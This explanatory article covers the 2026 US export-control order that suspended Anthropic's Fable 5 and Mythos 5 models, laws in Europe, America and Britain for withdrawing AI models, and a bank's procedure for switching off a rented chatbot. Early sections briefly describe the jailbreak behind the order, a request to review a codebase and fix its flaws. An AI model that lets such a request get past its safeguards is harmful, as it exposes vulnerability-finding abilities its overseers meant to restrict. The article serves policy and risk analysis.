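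The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says that a call at 1 pm Eastern time, with no earlier warning, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained national security threat. Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, describes three calls between Dario Amodei and about six senior officials. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Both models were still on sale when the 90 minutes ran out.

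At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that made the demand a legal order. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Users lost access by about 10 pm that day.

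### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order did not bar American citizens from using the models. But US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered, for example, a French engineer visiting Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many requests also come through other firms' software, from people Anthropic never identifies.

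| | What the government ordered | What Anthropic chose |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5:21 pm on 12 June | Nothing in writing, though officials demanded removal within 90 minutes | To keep both models on sale |
| Users | No foreign nationals without a licence | To cut off everyone |
| Other Claude models | No restriction | To keep selling them |
| Cloud hosts | No foreign access through any route | To ask Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to revoke access in every region |

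On the first night, Anthropic had little choice but to cut off everyone, because each wrong guess about a user's nationality could have been an offence. It had more options over the following weeks. For instance, it could have tried to restore service to American organisations that vouched for their users, although a mistake by one of them might still have exposed Anthropic to penalties. A journalist can fairly write that the government forced the suspension, but not that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because it was dangerous, since Anthropic thought the model safe enough to sell and said so on the night it cut off access.

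### Anthropic's objection and the reply to it

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted the process to be set out in statute, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

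Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed out of line with the report's contents.

A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the fault or paused access. Others thought the company had invited the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company which keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. His argument has some merit.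 Anthropic had called models of this class too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to worry about any way around Fable 5's safeguards, even one that turned out to expose nothing new.

Anthropic has since told British MPs that it would withdraw a model if the intelligence services or the UK's AI Security Institute gave it convincing evidence of danger, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. This wording leaves the company to decide whether the evidence is convincing. In June, American officials thought they had such evidence, but Anthropic looked at it, disagreed, and kept selling the model until the law required it to stop. Anthropic may well have been right about the evidence.

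### The return and its conditions

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 to 16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington; the talks end without agreement |
| 23 June | A legal technology company sues the government over the order |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for listed organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff; Fable 5 stays barred |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
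| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own services, with the cloud hosts to follow |

Some accounts give an earlier return date. Tech Jacks Solutions wrongly reported that access had been restored on 18 June with nationality checks, and acknowledged the error in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026). The dates in the table match Anthropic's announcement and reports from news organisations such as DW.

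In his letter of 26 June on the partial return, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time and the licence requirement if circumstances changed, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Four days later he wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

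Anthropic had trained a new filter by then. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's announcement lists what it will do:

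- give government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic was already doing some of this. But unlike a promise in its safety framework, these undertakings were made to a government that could impose controls again if Anthropic broke them. That makes them commitments in the full sense, although the public cannot see exactly what Anthropic agreed to.

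### Doubts about the legal basis

Nobody had used export controls this way before. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules he cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality.

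A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export at all. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training on the answers. That risk is real, and Anthropic has often complained of it. But the rules also exempt software in the form that machines run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of extraction alone has therefore not counted as release before.

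Rep. Liccardo's office also raised the order's wider effects on American AI in its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A cabinet secretary could therefore take a leading product off the world market in an evening without consulting another department.

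The government can also restrict access without an order. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). An executive order signed that month had set up voluntary government review before release. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Altman said publicly he disliked the government picking the customers.

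### Standing powers in Europe, America and Britain

The European Union has the most explicit rules, and its AI Act puts the first duty on companies. Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that scores people's credit, must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the national regulator. The regulator can then order the company to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, normally within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the regulator can ban the system from the national market.

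For uses such as credit scoring, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, they postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even after these dates, the duty to suspend would not cover a chatbot that only explains a bank's fees, because it is not high-risk under the Act.

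The European Commission supervises general-purpose models such as Claude. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A similar power in America would have met at least part of Anthropic's objection, because it would have been set out in a statute and a company could have challenged its use in court.

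American lawmakers have proposed something similar, though none of their proposals is law. In July Representative Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to rely awkwardly on an export law to stop Anthropic's models. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill would make AI companies report incidents and provide for a graded response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. By early December members of Congress had also proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

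The British government has AI experts but no power to stop a model. Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, told MPs on 13 October that it could not prevent a company from releasing a model that the institute considered dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). A month earlier, the government had rejected a proposal for a legal "kill switch". It argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not prevent its misuse abroad, as quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). This argument holds for an attack launched from another country, but it is a weaker reason for having no power over a faulty service that British companies sell to British customers.

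The MPs disagreed with the government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of a power to stop AI systems among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a launch, and suspend services already in use. Anthropic's witness told the MPs that rules should be mandatory. OpenAI's witness wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reports, while Google DeepMind's and Meta's witnesses would not endorse a binding legal framework.

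### When the model runs on someone else's machines

Even a developer willing to withdraw a model may be unable to stop it alone, because the developer can withdraw only the copies it controls. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told the same hearing that if his company controlled a dangerous model, it could pause the model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it. He added that OpenAI does not always control a model that somebody else makes available. Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, also said that the ability to switch a model off depends on who provides it.

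The June suspension shows how access is withdrawn when everyone cooperates. AWS confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for users in all regions, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why*. AWS had strong reasons to agree because an export order was in force and its own parent company had raised the alarm. Nobody has yet published a case in which a developer wanted to withdraw a model and the host wanted to keep selling it. Their contract would presumably settle the dispute, but such contracts are private.

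The name of a cloud service doesn't always show who runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast version on Google Cloud in two forms, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google. On Microsoft's service, Anthropic hosts the fast version itself. Anthropic can presumably cut off the copies it manages directly, but would need Google's help with the rest. Customers should ask which form they are buying, because it also affects how soon service returns. In July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform first and promised the cloud hosts only that it would follow "as quickly as possible".

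A host can also act against the developer's wishes. Amazon could have stopped serving Fable 5 on its machines when its researchers found the jailbreak. Instead, Amazon took its concerns to Anthropic and then to officials, and everyone lost access.

A developer cannot shut down a model once people have downloaded its weights. Taking the files down prevents only new downloads, and everyone already running a copy decides separately whether to stop. The British committee's report has a section on stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed. These safeguards have to be in place before publication because little can be done afterwards. Downloadable models also limit what withdrawing other models can achieve, because an order to an American company cannot remove a capability that is already in public weights. One of the eight models that reproduced the attack in Anthropic's tests was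 Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models.

If a business runs its own copy of a model, nobody can suddenly take it away. The business is then responsible for noticing faults and switching the model off, because nobody else will.

### A procedure for stopping a rented model

A firm that uses another company's AI usually can't repair the model, but it can prepare to stop using it, which few banks have done. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) reports that Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services, asked 230 American banking professionals where they felt least prepared. About 72 per cent named either reporting AI failures to regulators or the procedure for shutting a model down. Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which gains if banks worry about this, but their advice is sound and takes little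 effort to follow. American bank regulators left generative AI out of the model risk guidance they issued in April 2026, so a bank has to work out most of the details for itself.

A hypothetical bank has a website chatbot that answers questions about fees, cards and payments, using a model rented through a cloud host. At busy times the chatbot handles 1,200 conversations an hour, or 20 a minute. All the figures here are made up, and a real bank would use its own.

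The bank first lists every AI system it uses and names an owner for each high-risk one. An individual is a better owner than a committee because one person can be reached by phone. For the chatbot, the owner might be the head of online services, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

The owner should not be the only person who can stop the chatbot, since its success is probably one of the owner's targets. Joseph Wallace, who runs AI and data governance at Adobe, describes one solution in *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). Every AI system at Adobe has a named owner, and people can escalate problems to a central steering committee. The committee reports to the trust and security organisation rather than to the product team, so someone who rejects a product doesn't work for the person who would benefit from its approval.

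Wallace gives no example of the committee stopping anything, and a right to hear escalated problems is weaker than a right to switch a system off. The bank should go further and put the right to switch off its chatbot in writing. Its duty officer in operational risk can stop the chatbot at any hour without asking anyone. The owner can stop it too, but only the risk department can approve a restart.

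#### Setting the triggers

To decide how strong a suspicion justifies shutting down the chatbot, the bank compares the cost of stopping with the cost of carrying on. When the chatbot is off, a menu of fixed answers handles 700 of the 1,200 hourly enquiries, 200 customers give up or come back later, and staff take 300 extra calls at $6 each. Stopping therefore costs $1,800 an hour, not counting the customers' annoyance.

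Suppose a fault makes the chatbot misstate overdraft fees in 5 per cent of conversations, or 60 an hour. If each wrong answer costs $80 in refunds and staff time, the fault costs $4,800 an hour. Switching the chatbot off costs $1,800 an hour, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1,800 ÷ 4,800, or 37.5 per cent. If the chatbot might instead be showing 12 customers an hour somebody else's account details, at $5,000 a case, leaving it on could cost $60,000 an hour. The bank should then switch it off if the chance of this exceeds 3 per cent.

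The two faults therefore need different triggers. One credible report of leaked account details stops the chatbot at once. For wrong fees, an automatic check compares one conversation in five with the bank's price list, or 60 every 15 minutes. At a 5 per cent error rate, the check has about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least two errors in a batch of 60, if it misses none. If it finds two, it pages the duty officer, who must stop the chatbot unless they can show within ten minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its research runs also requires a stop when there is doubt.

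In the table, the fault starts at 9 am after an overnight change to the model, and engineers need six hours to fix it once the chatbot is off.

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 9:15, from the automatic check | 9:40, from a customer's complaint |
| Decision to stop | 9:25, by the duty officer | 1:00 pm, after calls between the product team, the risk department and the supplier |
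| Chatbot off | 9:30 | 1:30 pm |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 270 |
| Cost of putting them right | $2,400 | $21,600 |
| Six hours without the chatbot | $10,800 | $10,800 |
| Total | $13,200 | $32,400 |

Most of the cost in the first column comes from the stop itself. Managers hesitate partly because that cost is certain and begins the same day, while the cost of wrong answers comes later and may fall on another department.

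#### Testing the stop

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had to improvise when its order-routing system malfunctioned. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, incoming orders triggered old code that kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

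Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight had no written procedure to guide its staff, so its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run the old code as well. Disconnecting the system before looking for the cause would have prevented most of the loss.

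A chatbot does damage far more slowly, but the bank can make the same mistake by trying to repair it while it is live. A drill twice a year would show whether the switch and the duty officer's login still work. It would also test the fallback. If each of the 300 extra calls takes ten minutes, the bank needs 50 people free to answer them, and a drill could reveal that only 20 are available before a real shutdown does. Duffus and May warn that a kill switch is useless in practice if managers won't disable the system because essential work would stop with it.

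#### Losing the model without warning

The bank also needs a plan in case the model behind its chatbot is suspended, as Fable 5 was, even though the chatbot is working well. At 12 busy hours a day, 18 days of using the fixed menu and handling extra calls would cost the bank about $389,000. Keeping a second model ready might take 40 hours of testing every three months, or $12,000 a year at $75 an hour. This is worth paying for if the bank thinks the yearly chance of such a suspension is above about 3 per cent.

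The second model should come from a different developer, since an order like Lutnick's might cover everything a company sells. Fable 5's customers were fortunate that Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to check a substitute against their data rules and their promises to customers before sending it any work. They should also look for forgotten links to the suspended model in internal tools and automatic fallback settings, and record when access ended and what replaced it.

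If a supplier runs the whole chatbot, the bank's duty officer may be unable to turn it off directly, so much depends on the contract. Duffus and May recommend terms that require the supplier to report incidents promptly, pass on complaints that suggest a problem with the AI, and give notice when it changes the model. With that notice, the bank in the example would have known where to look at 9:15. The bank should also require the supplier to turn off the chatbot within a fixed number of minutes of a call from the duty officer, and to provide a phone number that someone answers at night.
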